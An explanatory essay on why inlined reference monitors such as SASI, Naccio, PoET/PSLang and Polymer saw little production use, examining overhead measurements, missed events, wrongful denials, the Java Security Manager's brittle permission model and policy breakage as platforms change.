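# Why inlined reference monitors saw little production adoption

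## What inlined reference monitors are and what became of the prototypes

An inlined reference monitor (IRM) is a security check that a tool writes into a program's own code before the program runs. When the program reaches an action that a policy forbids, the added code stops it. Researchers at Cornell, MIT, Princeton and other universities built such tools from 1999 on, most of them for Java, and the tools worked on real programs. Few seem to have been used outside research. The reasons still matter because developers now check the actions of AI agents against written policies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one system that does this and likens its monitor to the IRMs of that period.

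### A monitor inside the program

A reference monitor is a component that checks every security-relevant event in a program and blocks those a policy forbids. A security-relevant event is any action that a policy can mention, such as a file read or a network send. The idea of a reference monitor is older than inlining. Operating systems contain one for files. A program can open a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can refuse the request.

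According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), engineers expect such a monitor to mediate every relevant access, resist tampering and stay small enough for people to analyse. Complete mediation means that no security-relevant event escapes the monitor. The monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must be correct for the policy to hold, so keeping it small leaves fewer places for a fatal bug.

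An inlined reference monitor (IRM) runs inside the program it monitors. A tool called a rewriter takes a finished program and inserts checks before the instructions that can produce security-relevant events. Most rewriters work on compiled code, so they don't need the source, and the trusted computing base includes the rewriter but not the compiler. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, list three things that anyone writing an IRM has to define: the events, the state that the monitor keeps about earlier events, and the updates, which are the code that runs at an event, changes the state and blocks the action if necessary.

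Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, wrote their policies as security automata. A security automaton is a state machine that reads a program's actions in order. Its transition relation determines the next state from the current state and the next action. If the relation has no transition for that action, the policy forbids it, so the automaton rejects it and the program halts.

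Their running example is the policy "no message sent after a file is read", which needs two states. The automaton begins in *start*, where the program may do anything, including send messages. Reading a file moves it to *noSnd*. There, a send has no transition, and every other event leaves the state unchanged.

SASI (Security Automata SFI Implementation), the system that Erlingsson and Schneider built, turns this drawing into code in a roundabout way. Its rewriter first puts a copy of the whole automaton before every single instruction of the program. It then works out, copy by copy, which transitions the instruction that follows could trigger, deletes the others, and compiles what remains. Before an addition or a comparison nothing remains, so those instructions run as they did before. In a Java program that reads a file and later sends a message, the result looks like this:

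| Place in the program | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted before the read | `ldc 1` | Loads 1, the number that stands for *noSnd* |
| | `putstatic SASIJVML/state` | Stores it as the current state |
| The read | Original call | Reads the file |
| Inserted before the send | `getstatic SASIJVML/state` | Loads the current state |
| | `ifeq SUCCEED` | Skips to the send if the state is 0, which is *start* |
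| | `invokestatic SASIJVML/FAIL` | Otherwise halts the program |
| The send | Original call | Sends the message |

The whole monitor for this pair of actions is one stored number and five instructions. The state changes just before the read, so even a failed read stops the program from sending afterwards.

The policy behind the table is only a few lines long, and it names one Java method for reading a file and one for sending. The reading method fetches a single byte. Java's file class has another method that reads many bytes into an array, and a program that used it to read a file could then send anything. This is a missed event, an action the policy should cover but does not because its author left out one way of performing it. Erlingsson and Schneider meant the policy as an illustration, so this is not a criticism of them. The rewriter would still have worked correctly, because complete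 mediation covers only the events that the policy's author named.

Rewriters can also fail to achieve complete mediation. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, call it non-trivial when rewriting object-oriented code. A call instruction in such code names a method, but which version of the method runs can depend on the object it is called on at run time.

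The example policy errs in the other direction as well. A mail program that reads its settings file at startup could never send mail under it. Blocking a legitimate action because the policy lacks a grant for it is a wrongful denial, and this policy would produce a great many. There is a reason why policy authors end up with rules this blunt, and Schneider and colleagues state it exactly. Write $\Gamma$ for the set of executions that a policy allows. A monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce the policy only if $\Gamma$ is a safety property, which means that for every execution $\sigma$

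$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the execution and $\tau$ is any continuation. A forbidden execution, in other words, goes wrong at some definite step, and nothing that happens later can put it right. Read-then-send fits the definition, since the send is that step.

A user of the policy probably wants a different rule, one that keeps the file's contents on the machine. A monitor can't enforce that rule, because whether a message carries information from a file depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor has access only to the current execution. So the policy's author falls back on a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Schneider and colleagues warn that a stricter rule may also forbid executions that don't violate the intended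 one.

### Keeping the program away from its own monitor

An inserted check sits in the same memory as the program it guards, without the hardware memory protection that a kernel has. A hostile program could therefore try to overwrite the check's stored state, jump past the check, or load new code that contains no checks.

Java's type-safe bytecode provides most of this protection. A program can use data only in the ways its type permits and can jump only to places the language allows, so the original program cannot name SASI's state variable or jump over the inserted instructions. The policy must still forbid two features that plenty of ordinary Java software uses: reflection, which lets a program inspect itself while it runs, and dynamic class loading, which lets it bring in new code.

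Compiled C code for Intel's x86 processors comes with no such guarantees, so SASI has to supply them. It places a memory-protection policy before the user's policy, so that a check precedes every write and every jump the program could use to attack the monitor. This works only on code compiled by gcc, because that code does not modify itself and jumps only to labels that gcc knows about.

Erlingsson and Schneider found that all this added about 5,150 lines to the trusted computing base for x86, from the policy parser to the rewriter. They left out optimisations that needed a wider analysis of the program, for fear of making the trusted base bigger. In arguing for IRMs, Schneider and colleagues compared them with Windows 2000, whose source ran to millions of lines. The comparison somewhat favours IRMs, since a rewritten program still needs an operating system underneath it, and in Java's case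 a virtual machine.

The figure also grew. In *Flexible In-lined Reference Monitor Certification*, Sridhar and Hamlen (2011) worried that the trusted computing base of newer IRM frameworks could become extremely large. Many of these frameworks used aspect-oriented programming, where a programmer writes a piece of code once and a tool weaves it into every matching place, which meant trusting both the library of these pieces and the weaving tool. Rewriters and policies also changed often in response to new attacks, so a proof that one version was correct soon lost its value. Sridhar and Hamlen's remedy was a small, separate checker that examines each rewritten program and rejects any it cannot show to be safe.

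### What inlining promised

Inlining avoids two kinds of overhead that come with a separate monitor. With a separate monitor, the processor has to make a context switch from the program to the monitor and back at each event. Schneider and colleagues also cite the overhead of copying data from one memory space to the other.

The second drawback is that a kernel can enforce policies only on system calls, the requests that programs make to it. The Melissa and Love Bug viruses show how much this leaves out. Each arrived as a script inside an e-mail. When the user opened the message, the mail program ran the script, which read the address book and mailed out copies of itself. At the level of system calls, this was just the user's own mail program reading the user's own file and sending mail, as usual. A monitor inside the mail program can have a rule about scripts because the mail program handles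 them as distinct objects.

Four prototypes attempted this, and each changed something different. SASI generalized software fault isolation (the SFI in its name), which used inserted checks to keep a program's reads, writes and jumps inside a fixed region of memory. SASI accepted any rule expressible as a security automaton, written in a small notation called SAL.

Naccio, from MIT, appeared in the same year and separated policies from platform details. Evans and Twyman's *Flexible Policy-Directed Code Safety* describes policies written in terms of abstract resources, for example "*n* bytes go to this file". A separate description, the platform interface, recorded which Java or Windows calls corresponded to each operation on a resource. Naccio could also change what a program did, for instance by slowing its network traffic to a set rate, whereas SASI could only have halted the program.

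PoET/PSLang (Policy Enforcement Toolkit and Policy Specification Language) was Cornell's successor to SASI. It dropped support for x86 but kept support for Java, and its policy language looked somewhat like Java. In *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection*, Erlingsson and Schneider (2000) generated two monitors for Java's own access rule, which grants or refuses a permission according to the chain of method calls in progress. One of the monitors was competitive with Java's built-in implementation.

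Polymer, from 2005, was designed for combining policies. In Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, a policy responds to each event with one of six suggestions: treat the event as irrelevant, allow it, run other code first, substitute a result, raise an error, or halt the program. Suggestions have no effect until accepted, so a larger policy can query several smaller ones and resolve conflicts between them, for example by choosing the most restrictive suggestion.

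### The verdict of 1999

Erlingsson and Schneider wrote in the last section of their SASI retrospective that they did not feel either version "could become a practical tool", and they gave two reasons.

The first was SAL, in which a policy has to record all relevant history in one unstructured current state. To enforce a policy that requires a program to use the same character string in each of several operations, the monitor has to remember the string, but a SAL state can't store it.

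The other problem was that the events policies checked were machine instructions, and compiled x86 code contains hardly any trace of the things people want policies about. Checking every instruction had seemed a powerful basis for policies because everything a program does is made of instructions. But x86 code does not even contain explicit functions; a "function call" is a run of instructions that resembles the compiler's usual way of making one. Policy writers therefore had to embed a small disassembler in the policy to recognise such patterns, which Erlingsson and Schneider found awkward and error-prone. Rewriting C++ source code would have solved this, but it would have added the C++ compiler to the trusted computing base. They preferred to continue with Java, whose bytecode still contains the names of classes and methods.

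The list of complaints does not include speed or breakage. The researchers were "pleasantly surprised" that their modifications left programs working correctly.

The retrospective's two complaints don't explain why the field as a whole saw little adoption, because other tools addressed both almost at once. Schneider and colleagues say they built PoET/PSLang because they wanted a friendlier policy language and saw advantages in Java bytecode. Neither Naccio nor Polymer used machine-level events for its policies. If SAL and x86 instructions had been the main obstacle, at least one of these three tools should have fared visibly better than SASI.

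### Whether anyone adopted them

Whether inlined reference monitors reached production depends on what counts as adoption. A reasonable standard is that the tool ships in a maintained product, it is on by default, and people other than its developers rely on it. A successful experiment on someone else's program meets none of these conditions.

SASI fails on its authors' own word. They put demonstrations of both versions on the web and went on to build something else.

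The evidence for Naccio is weaker. Evans and Twyman described a prototype and offered examples for download. The project's web page, the University of Virginia's *Policy-Directed Code Safety* (2000), lists its last update as 1 October 2000. This suggests that the project had stopped, but somebody may have gone on using the code.

PoET had at least one further application, though only as a research design. *Policy-Carrying, Policy-Enforcing Digital Objects* describes how PoET can merge a policy into the bytecode of digital objects, so that the rules for using an object travel with it. This is the closest any of the four prototypes came to a second use.

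Polymer had the most realistic trial. Bauer and colleagues wrote a policy of about 1,800 lines for e-mail programs and ran it on Pooka, an existing mail client of some 50,000 lines, without inspecting or changing Pooka's source. The policy logged incoming mail, asked the user to confirm the recipients of outgoing mail and blocked attempts to create executable files. It also sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to a demonstration address at Princeton, which showed that a monitor can insert actions of its own but would not be acceptable in a released product.

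*Security Policy Enforcement by Automated Program-Rewriting* (Hamlen, 2006) describes a later IRM system for Microsoft's .NET platform, which Hamlen built after two internships at Microsoft Research. The internships show that Microsoft had contact with the idea, but not whether it put the idea into a product.

There is direct testimony only for SASI. For Naccio, PoET/PSLang and Polymer, the case that they went unused in production rests on an absence of reports. Their papers describe prototypes and experiments and mention no product that shipped with them, but a company could have run PoET on its servers for years without publishing anything about it.

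Researchers gave conflicting accounts of the state of the field. Ten years after SASI, Jones and Hamlen, in *Enforcing IRM Security Policies*, still called IRMs "an emerging paradigm", which suggests they were not widely used. Two years later, Sridhar and Hamlen wrote that IRMs had "gained much popularity as successful security enforcement mechanisms". Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that IRMs saw little adoption, but the systems they discuss are mostly research prototypes. One of the works they cite for the growing popularity is on Native Client (NaCl), Google's system for running compiled code safely in a web browser. NaCl is an IRM in the broad sense because it inserts checks, but it is very different from Polymer.

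NaCl and software fault isolation use fixed-property checks, which are inserted to enforce one property that is the same for every program. In this case, the property is that the program stays inside its own memory and jumps only to permitted places. SASI, PoET/PSLang, Naccio and Polymer instead enforce programmable policies, which someone writes for a particular program, organisation or task.

Sridhar and Hamlen point out that when policies are programmable, the adequacy of the inserted checks has to be shown again for each new policy. NaCl and PittSFIeld, a similar tool, rely on a machine-checked proof that their checks are adequate. That proof covers one narrow policy on memory and control flow, so the tools' makers had to do the work only once.

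Inserted checks did reach production, in control-flow integrity (checks on where a program may jump) and in the search server Elasticsearch, among other places. Claims about poor adoption should therefore be limited to what the prototypes were built to offer, a general tool with which an organisation writes its own policies and has a rewriter put them into other people's programs. There is no record of such a tool in production use.

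### Were the inserted checks too slow?

Measurements by the prototypes' developers suggest that the code an inlined reference monitor adds makes only one kind of program too slow for people to want to use.

Erlingsson and Schneider compared the x86 version of SASI with MiSFIT, a specialised tool for software fault isolation. They gave SASI no policy beyond its built-in memory protection, so that both tools enforced the same rule. They averaged 30 runs of three benchmarks on a 266 MHz Pentium II. The first two columns of figures give running time as a multiple of the unmodified program's.

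| Benchmark | MiSFIT | SASI | SASI's time divided by MiSFIT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-eviction hotlist | 2.378 | 3.643 | 1.53 |
| Logical log-structured disk | 1.576 | 1.654 | 1.05 |
| MD5 message digest | 1.331 | 1.363 | 1.02 |

The hotlist program accesses memory constantly, and each access triggers a check. Under SASI it took 3.6 times as long to run, which would put off most users, so slowness is a plausible reason for the low adoption of IRMs for memory-heavy C programs. But MiSFIT, the specialised tool, also more than doubled the running time on that benchmark. Most of the slowdown comes from memory protection, which any IRM for x86 needs before it can enforce more interesting policies, and on two of the three programs SASI's generality added 5 per cent or less. Erlingsson and Schneider admit that MiSFIT does considerably better on some other programs, which they attribute to its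 optimising the code it adds.

Java programs do not need those memory checks. Java 1.1 came with a Security Manager, which Java's libraries call before sensitive operations to check whether those operations are allowed. Erlingsson and Schneider rebuilt it with SASI, placing their checks at the same points and calling the same check functions. Small timing tests found no statistical difference in overhead between the two. Erlingsson and Schneider expected SASI to outperform the Security Manager by up to a factor of four in some settings, because SASI inserts nothing where a check is bound to succeed, while Java's libraries call the Security Manager regardless. They based that estimate on the Naccio benchmarks, not on a test of SASI.

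Evans and Twyman tested Naccio against the Security Manager, using the policy that Sun's HotJava browser applied to untrusted applets (small programs inside web pages). On a benchmark that archived 3,152 files totalling 10 megabytes, Naccio slowed the program by 84 per cent and the Security Manager slowed it by 153 per cent. On a networking benchmark, Naccio was slightly slower than the Security Manager because it had to create its own object for each connection. A network-only policy barely slowed the archiving program, since Naccio inserts checks only where the policy requires them. Under more demanding policies, such as keeping a running count of bytes read and written, Naccio slowed the archiver a little more than the Security Manager did under the applet policy.

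The researchers measured their own tools on a handful of programs, and Evans and Twyman ran Java without the just-in-time compiler that speeds up most Java code, so the percentages would be different on an ordinary installation. Still, Sun shipped the Security Manager despite its slowness, and browsers used it on every applet, so a slowdown of roughly that size evidently did not rule a mechanism out.

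Rewriting programs also takes time. Naccio's prototype processed about 15 kilobytes of program per second, which Evans and Twyman conceded would be unacceptable in most actual uses, though easy to improve. Polymer took 107 seconds to process the 28,742 methods of Java's standard libraries, which it had to do only once, and it doubled the time to load a class to 12 milliseconds.

The time Polymer adds to each monitored event is more of a worry. Handing control to a Polymer policy and back took about 0.62 milliseconds. Bauer and colleagues call this very low, and they rarely noticed it in a mail client. But a program that triggered a thousand monitored events per second would spend 62% of its time on the handovers alone. The delay is tolerable for a policy that monitors infrequent events, such as opening messages, but far too long for one that monitors every byte read.

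For the Java tools, then, slowness explains little of the low adoption unless the policy covers very frequent events. The Security Manager experiment suggests another obstacle, the work of writing a policy, which benchmarks don't measure. Erlingsson and Schneider's SASI policy was only about four pages long because Sun's engineers had already gone through the libraries, decided which operations were dangerous and written the functions that check them. The policy reused both the list of operations and the functions.

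## The work of writing a complete policy for a large programming interface

A policy is incomplete if it misses events or denies actions it should allow. Erlingsson and Schneider reused the work of Sun's engineers when they rebuilt the Security Manager, but an organisation with its own rule could not do this. Its policy author had to check the rule against the whole programming interface, meaning every method the platform offers to programs.

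### Naming every way to read a file

SASI's example policy forbids sending a message after reading a file, but it misses reads into an array. The policy identifies methods by their full names, which end in Java's shorthand for their argument and return types. It lists `read()I`, which takes no arguments and returns an integer, but not `read([B)I`, which reads into a byte array. Because the names differ, SASI's rewriter inserts no code for the second method.

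The program can then send the bytes one at a time with `write(I)V`, the method the policy names for sending. The inserted check runs before each send but allows it, because the automaton is still in *start*.

Java 1.1 had plenty of other routes past this policy:

| Route | Why the policy misses it |
|---|---|
| `InputStream.read()`, called on a file stream | The instruction names the general type `InputStream`, whatever the object really is |
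| `RandomAccessFile.read()` | A different class that also reads files |
| `FileReader.read()` | Library code does the reading, into an array |
| `SocketOutputStream.write` with an array | The name has a different ending |
| `DatagramSocket.send` | Sends a single packet without opening a connection |
| `URL.openStream()` | Requests a web page, and the program can put the file's contents in the address |
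| `Runtime.exec` | Starts a separate program, which runs without any checks |

Calls through a general type are the hardest to handle, because Java programmers write them all the time. A program normally gets its stream for sending from `Socket.getOutputStream()`. Java declares the result as a plain `OutputStream`, so the instruction that sends the data names `OutputStream.write`. Adding that method to the policy catches the missed sends, but it also forbids writing to files and to memory after a read, since Java uses `OutputStream` for those too. A better check would look up the object's actual class at run time. This was probably possible, because SASI's policy language can refer to the state of the Java virtual machine, but the policy would have been much longer.

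The first example policies for Polymer have similar gaps. *A Language and System for Composing Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2004) includes a policy that allows network connections only to machines on the local network. A Java program can open a connection by calling a constructor of the `Socket` class. The policy monitors the constructor that takes the other machine's name as text, but not the one that takes an address the program has already looked up. A program that uses the second constructor can connect to any machine without Polymer consulting the policy.

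Another of their example policies limits how many files a program may hold open. It leaves out `RandomAccessFile`, so a program can open as many files as it likes through that class. It also subtracts one from its count at every call to close a file, so a program can lower the count twice by closing the same file twice, which Java allows.

These too are teaching examples, and Bauer and colleagues immediately describe a feature that helps with the problem. But the people who wrote the examples for SASI and Polymer had built the tools and knew Java well, and nothing in the tools would have warned them about the gaps. The researchers knew roughly how long the full lists were. Bauer and colleagues wrote that Java's standard libraries have a dozen or so methods for opening a file. Evans and Twyman wrote that to limit how much a program writes to files, a policy author has to know about "dozens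 of different methods".

Ordinary use also does not reveal missed events, because an honest program runs normally under a policy with a gap in it.

### Granting everything the program does

Wrongful denials make themselves known, because the program stops working. Suppose that a program uses 200 controlled operations, and that the policy's author grants each one correctly with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the program runs without any wrongful denial is then

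$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. These numbers are illustrative, and no measurement lies behind either of them. To have a 90% chance of a clean run, the author would have to grant each operation correctly with a probability of about 0.9995, which means one mistake in roughly 1,900 grants.

Assuming that mistakes are independent overstates how many policies contain one. An author who forgets one printing operation will probably forget the others too, so the mistakes cluster in fewer policies. A single run also rarely uses all 200 operations, so it may not reach a missing grant. The same figures imply an average of only two missing grants per policy, which seem easy to repair but are hard to find. A missing grant shows up only when the program reaches the operation, and if the program performs that operation once a month, this may happen long after the author has moved on.

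Fixing a policy that blocks harmless programs can open a security hole. Evans and Twyman give the example of a program that loads a font. Java's library reads system properties to find the font, so a policy that restricts those properties will block the program even if it is harmless. The obvious fix is to exempt the font-loading method from the check, but some versions of Java had this kind of hole, and programs could exploit font loading to get restricted information.

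### How large the interface became

According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, security checks throughout the early libraries were feasible because the libraries were small. Java 1.0 had only eight `java.*` packages. The next version added database connections, calls to objects on other machines, reflection and more. SASI's four-page specification covered `java.lang`, `java.io` and `java.util`, but not `java.net`, the package for network connections. By the time of Polymer, Bauer and colleagues found 3,948 classes in the `java` and `javax` packages of Java 1.4 when they rewrote them all.

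Mullan and Buckley give the most exact figures in *JEP 486*, written as the Security Manager was being retired. They count over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that must check for permission when the Security Manager is on. Roughly the same number, spread over 264 classes and 73 packages, are documented to throw an error if permission is missing.

More than 1,200 other methods must raise their own privileges. Mullan and Buckley give the example of the method that returns the current date and time, which reads a time-zone file that belongs to Java. The Security Manager checks the permissions of all the code that led to an operation, so an application without permission to read files would otherwise fail when it called this method. The library therefore has to assert its own, stronger permission before it opens the file.

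These counts measure the work of Java's library maintainers, so they overstate the work of writing a Security Manager policy, which was written in terms of permissions. There were only dozens of those. Someone writing an inlined monitor that names methods directly would have to consider closer to 1,000 methods, though only a fraction of them would matter for a policy that deals only with files.

The 1,200 methods that raise privileges suggest that a policy author also has to allow for what libraries do internally, which is easier to overlook. Polymer rewrites the libraries as well as the application, and it monitors a listed method wherever the call comes from. A Polymer policy against reading files would therefore also apply when a library reads its own data file, unless the author had allowed for it.

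### Why developers granted everything

From version 1.2 onwards, the Security Manager treated all code as untrusted until a policy file granted it permissions. OpenJDK calls this a "brittle permission model" and gives the example of a developer who only wants to stop an application from reading data it shouldn't. The developer enables the Security Manager and grants permission to read files from one directory. The application then fails as soon as it tries to write a file, because it has no write permission. The developer can't restrict a few resources and leave the rest alone, and there is no negative permission that would allow everything except reading files. The developer has to find and grant every permission the application needs. OpenJDK says that this requires careful notes on how the code interacts with every security-sensitive part of Java's libraries, which "is not a common developer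 workflow".

An application usually also needs the permissions of the libraries it calls. Developers can avoid working out which permissions are needed by adding one line to the policy file that grants `AllPermission`, which covers everything. OpenJDK describes this as the path of least resistance. Mullan and Buckley report that only a tiny number of applications ever turned the Security Manager on, and that in their experience most of those "blindly grant all permissions to their code".

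Both documents argue for removing the Security Manager, and neither contains a survey, so the word "most" rests on the experience of people who no longer wanted to maintain it. OpenJDK also names other causes of the low use, including speed. Java left the Security Manager off by default because the check at each operation is complex and often too slow.

The developers who granted every permission had still turned the Security Manager on and accepted the slowdown from its checks, so slowness doesn't explain the blanket grants. Those grants gave up nearly all of the benefit, which suggests that the policy itself was the obstacle.

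Even a correct list of grants may allow too much. OpenJDK notes that some permissions let code perform a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should require a more powerful permission. Inlined monitors have an advantage because a security automaton can forbid a combination of actions, but whoever writes the policy must still anticipate that combination.

### Moving the work into a mapping

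The builders of Naccio and Polymer knew about the long lists of methods, and both systems let a policy's author avoid them.

In Naccio, a policy author attaches checks to operations on abstract resources. The policy *LimitWrite*, which is about 15 lines long, forbids changing any existing file and allows a program to write at most a million bytes in total. One part forbids three operations: opening an existing file to overwrite it, opening one to append to it, and deleting one. Another part adds up the bytes at each write and compares the total with the limit. The policy author doesn't need to know which Java methods perform these operations, because the platform interface records that. Its entry for one of Java's file constructors, for example, first tests whether the file exists, then reports an overwrite if it does and a creation if it doesn't. Someone working directly with Java would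 have to know that the same constructor can both overwrite and create files.

Evans and Twyman list how many resource operations each of their sample policies used and how many Java methods Naccio wrapped in checks as a result. The last column excludes the 17 methods that every policy wraps to protect the monitor itself.

| Policy | What it restricts | Resource operations | Java methods wrapped |
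|---|---|---|---|
| LimitWrite | Changes to existing files, total bytes written | 3 | 13 |
| LimitNetwork | Hosts, bandwidth, total data transferred | 14 | 14 |
| TarCustom | Everything outside the normal job of one archiving program | 23 | 90 |
| JavaApplet | What a browser forbids to untrusted applets | 46 | 97 |
| Paranoid | Files, network, windows, threads and system properties | 51 | 113 |

*LimitWrite* as printed attaches code to four operations, so the 3 may be a mistake. The abstraction cut the number of names by a half to three-quarters for every policy except the network policy, where the number stayed the same. The real saving was probably larger, because the platform interface leaves many Java methods unwrapped and checks the methods they call. Without it, an author would have had to work out which methods those were.

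*TarCustom* shows how closely a policy can fit a single program. It allows the archiver to read only the files the user listed on the command line, and to overwrite one file whose name ends in `.tar`, but only when the user has asked for a new archive. It forbids all network use and ties the number of bytes written to the number read. The policy catches the mistake if a user accidentally types `tar -cf *`, which would replace the first file in the folder with an archive of the others. Evans and Twyman did not expect ordinary users to write policies this detailed. They thought experts would write most policies, and that a program's developers might supply one like *TarCustom*.

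The work of listing methods moves to whoever maintains the platform interface. For every Java method, that person has to decide whether to describe its effects or let it through and rely on checks further down. Evans and Twyman's rule was to describe a method only if they were "absolutely certain how it manipulates resources". A mistake in the platform interface causes a missed event in every policy that uses the resource, and correcting it fixes all of those policies at once. This arrangement works well when many policies share one platform interface and somebody maintains it. The University of Virginia's page for Naccio shows no update after October 2000, so a later user would probably have had to maintain the interface themselves.

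A platform interface also limits what a policy can express. Naccio's operation for writing to a file passes on the number of bytes but not the bytes themselves. A policy author who wanted to stop a program from writing credit card numbers to disk would have to change the platform interface, which requires the knowledge of Java that Naccio otherwise makes unnecessary.

Polymer's version of the idea is the abstract action, which groups several methods under one name. Bauer and colleagues define one called *GetMail*, which lists the methods for fetching e-mail in JavaMail, Java's standard mail library. One of these methods returns a single message, while another fills an array that the program passes to it. *GetMail* converts both results to an array of messages, so a policy that logs incoming mail needs only one rule. On a system with other methods for fetching mail, someone has to adjust *GetMail*,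 but the policy can stay as it is.

Wildcard patterns help with the simpler gaps. `Runtime.exec(..)` matches every version of that method, whatever its arguments. A similar pattern would have matched the array version of `read` that SASI's example missed, though it would not have matched `RandomAccessFile`.

With Polymer, an event can also be missed earlier, when the user writes the initial file listing every method that might affect security. Polymer inserts hooks only at the methods in this file. It must add the hooks in Java's own libraries before the virtual machine starts, and it generally cannot reload those libraries afterwards. If a new attack uses a library method missing from the file, updating the policy of a running program can't stop it. Bauer and colleagues advise policy writers who plan such updates to be conservative, which in practice means listing more methods than the current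 policy needs.

Bauer and colleagues' e-mail policy gives the best idea of how much work a serious policy takes. It has about 1,800 lines, or one for every 28 lines of the mail program in the trial. Some of it is reusable. One branch deals with class loading, reflection, system calls and memory, and they include it in all their larger policies. They also wrote the policy to work with any client that uses JavaMail, so in principle a second mail program would need little extra work. In their account of the test, they don't report how long the policy took to write or how often early versions blocked something they shouldn't have, which a company considering Polymer would have wanted to know.

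There is some evidence that policies were hard to write. According to *PoliSeer*, a paper about a later tool for managing complex policies, people could not specify, analyse or update Polymer policies in a straightforward way. The difficulty came from Polymer's design, not the size of Java's interface. So that people can safely build a large policy out of small ones, Polymer requires authors to put the code that makes a decision and the code that acts on it in separate methods. To write even a small policy correctly, an author has to understand the order in which Polymer calls these methods.

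### Forbidding only a few actions

OpenJDK's complaint is about a system that forbids everything that hasn't been explicitly permitted. An inlined monitor can instead allow everything except the actions listed in its policy, as in SASI's example policy. Polymer's monitor has no effect on unlisted methods.

Allowing operations by default removes most wrongful denials. If the author gets each operation right with probability 0.99, a policy that restricts only 5 of the program's 200 operations raises the chance of a run without a wrongful denial from 13% to 95%. The developer in OpenJDK's example could have written a rule about reading files and none about writing them.

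A policy can also mix the two approaches. The e-mail policy leaves most of the program's behaviour alone, but it refuses any network connection that is not on a list of permitted kinds. It is easy to leave a necessary kind off such a list. Bauer and colleagues describe theirs as allowing web connections and the standard e-mail connections, POP and IMAP. Those two protocols fetch mail, but mail programs normally send it by SMTP, which the description omits. The policy also processed outgoing mail, so the actual code presumably allowed SMTP in some way.

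The Security Manager was also less rigid than OpenJDK's complaint suggests, because the restriction applies only to policy files. A developer could instead write a custom Security Manager in Java that refused only certain requests. OpenJDK mentions that NetBeans, a programming environment, did this to prevent plug-ins from calling `System.exit`, which would shut down the whole application. Java developers could therefore already forbid a few actions without rewriting the program, and few of them seem to have done so.

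The more serious problem with allowing by default is that the policy author's oversights can go unnoticed. If the author has never heard of `RandomAccessFile`, a policy that forbids by default stops any program that uses the class, and the author soon hears about the wrongful denial. Under a policy that allows by default, the monitor misses the event, the program keeps running, and the gap stays open until somebody exploits it.

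Missed events are less likely than wrongful denials, but an attacker needs only one. If an interface has a dozen methods for opening a file, and the policy's author independently remembers each with probability 0.99, the chance of missing at least one is $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or about 11%. A policy for untrusted code would have to control many actions besides opening files.

How much gaps in a policy matter depends on whether it is meant to stop malicious programs or accidental errors. A program that is merely buggy isn't written to exploit gaps. *TarCustom* protects the user from a typing mistake, even if a hostile archiver could get around it.

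Mullan and Buckley take a similar view of `System.exit`. For applications that had used the Security Manager only to block calls to it, they suggest a small tool that rewrites code as Java loads it, and they supply an example. This tool is an inlined monitor with one security-relevant event and a policy that allows everything else. A program can also shut Java down with `Runtime.exit` or `Runtime.halt`, which a tool that looks only for `System.exit` would miss. This hardly matters for a careless plug-in, which will nearly always call `System.exit`, but the tool would be useless against hostile code. Mullan and Buckley say that truly malicious code had countless ways around this kind of interception even when the Security Manager did it.

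The work of writing a complete policy therefore explains well why inlined monitors were not used on programs that might be hostile, which is the use that the builders of SASI, Naccio and Polymer mostly had in mind. Small policies against accidents must have been rare for other reasons, because they could be written with little work (*LimitWrite* took 15 lines).

### Inferring a policy from observed runs

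Another way to reduce the work is to have a tool write the policy. The tool runs the program with everything allowed, logs each controlled operation, and then grants the logged operations. OpenJDK lists the lack of tools to infer and validate permissions as another reason developers avoided the Security Manager, but OpenJDK offers no evidence that more developers would have used it if they had such tools.

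An inlined monitor is well suited to collecting the log. Polymer included the main part, a policy called *Audit* that records everything a program does and how the policy it wraps responds. Bauer and colleagues used it to monitor mail programs that carried a trusted signature and otherwise ran without restrictions. They don't describe turning the log into a new policy.

Inference works well for operations that a program performs in every run, but less well for rare ones. If a program performs an operation in one run out of a hundred, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that the operation never appears in a hundred observed runs. If a program has twenty such operations, each occurring independently, it would take about 520 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing them all, which is feasible for an automated test suite but not for a person clicking through the program. Rare operations are also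 often the ones that handle failures, such as saving a user's work after a crash, where a wrongful denial does the most harm.

A log also needs interpretation. If the program read `/home/ann/report.txt` during the observed runs, the tool has to choose between granting access to that one file, Ann's whole folder, or all files. A narrow grant breaks the program for the next user, and a broad one removes much of the protection. The log records only what the program did, so somebody who knows what it should be allowed to do has to review the inferred policy. This is less work than writing a policy from scratch but requires much of the same knowledge.

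The tool does not prevent missed events, because it logs only the operations that somebody has listed as controlled. A method missing from the list will also be missing from the log and from any policy the tool infers.

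## Breakage when the platform or the program changes

A finished policy can later become incomplete. SASI's example policy dates from the time of Java 1.1. Java 1.4 added `FileChannel`, a class for reading files, and Java 7 added `Files.readAllBytes`. If a developer had switched a program to either one, the program would have worked as before, but the monitor would have missed every read made through it. Removing a class does less harm. JDK 26, a 2026 release of Java, dropped the applet classes, according to OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes*, so a rule about those classes no longer matches anything.

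The rewriter ages as well, because it relies on facts about programs and platforms that can change:

| What the rewriter relies on | A change that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set and file format | Java 7 demands extra type information in class files | Crash, because Java refuses to load the rewritten class |
| Compiler conventions | gcc puts a register to a new use | Missed events |
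| Method names | A new release adds or renames a method | Missed events |
| All code passing through the rewriter | The program starts to load plug-ins while it runs | Missed events, or wrongful denials if the policy forbids loading |
| A single thread | An update adds a background thread | Missed events, or a program that hangs |
| No check on the program's exact bytes | The publisher signs the program | The device refuses the program, or restricts it and causes wrongful denials |

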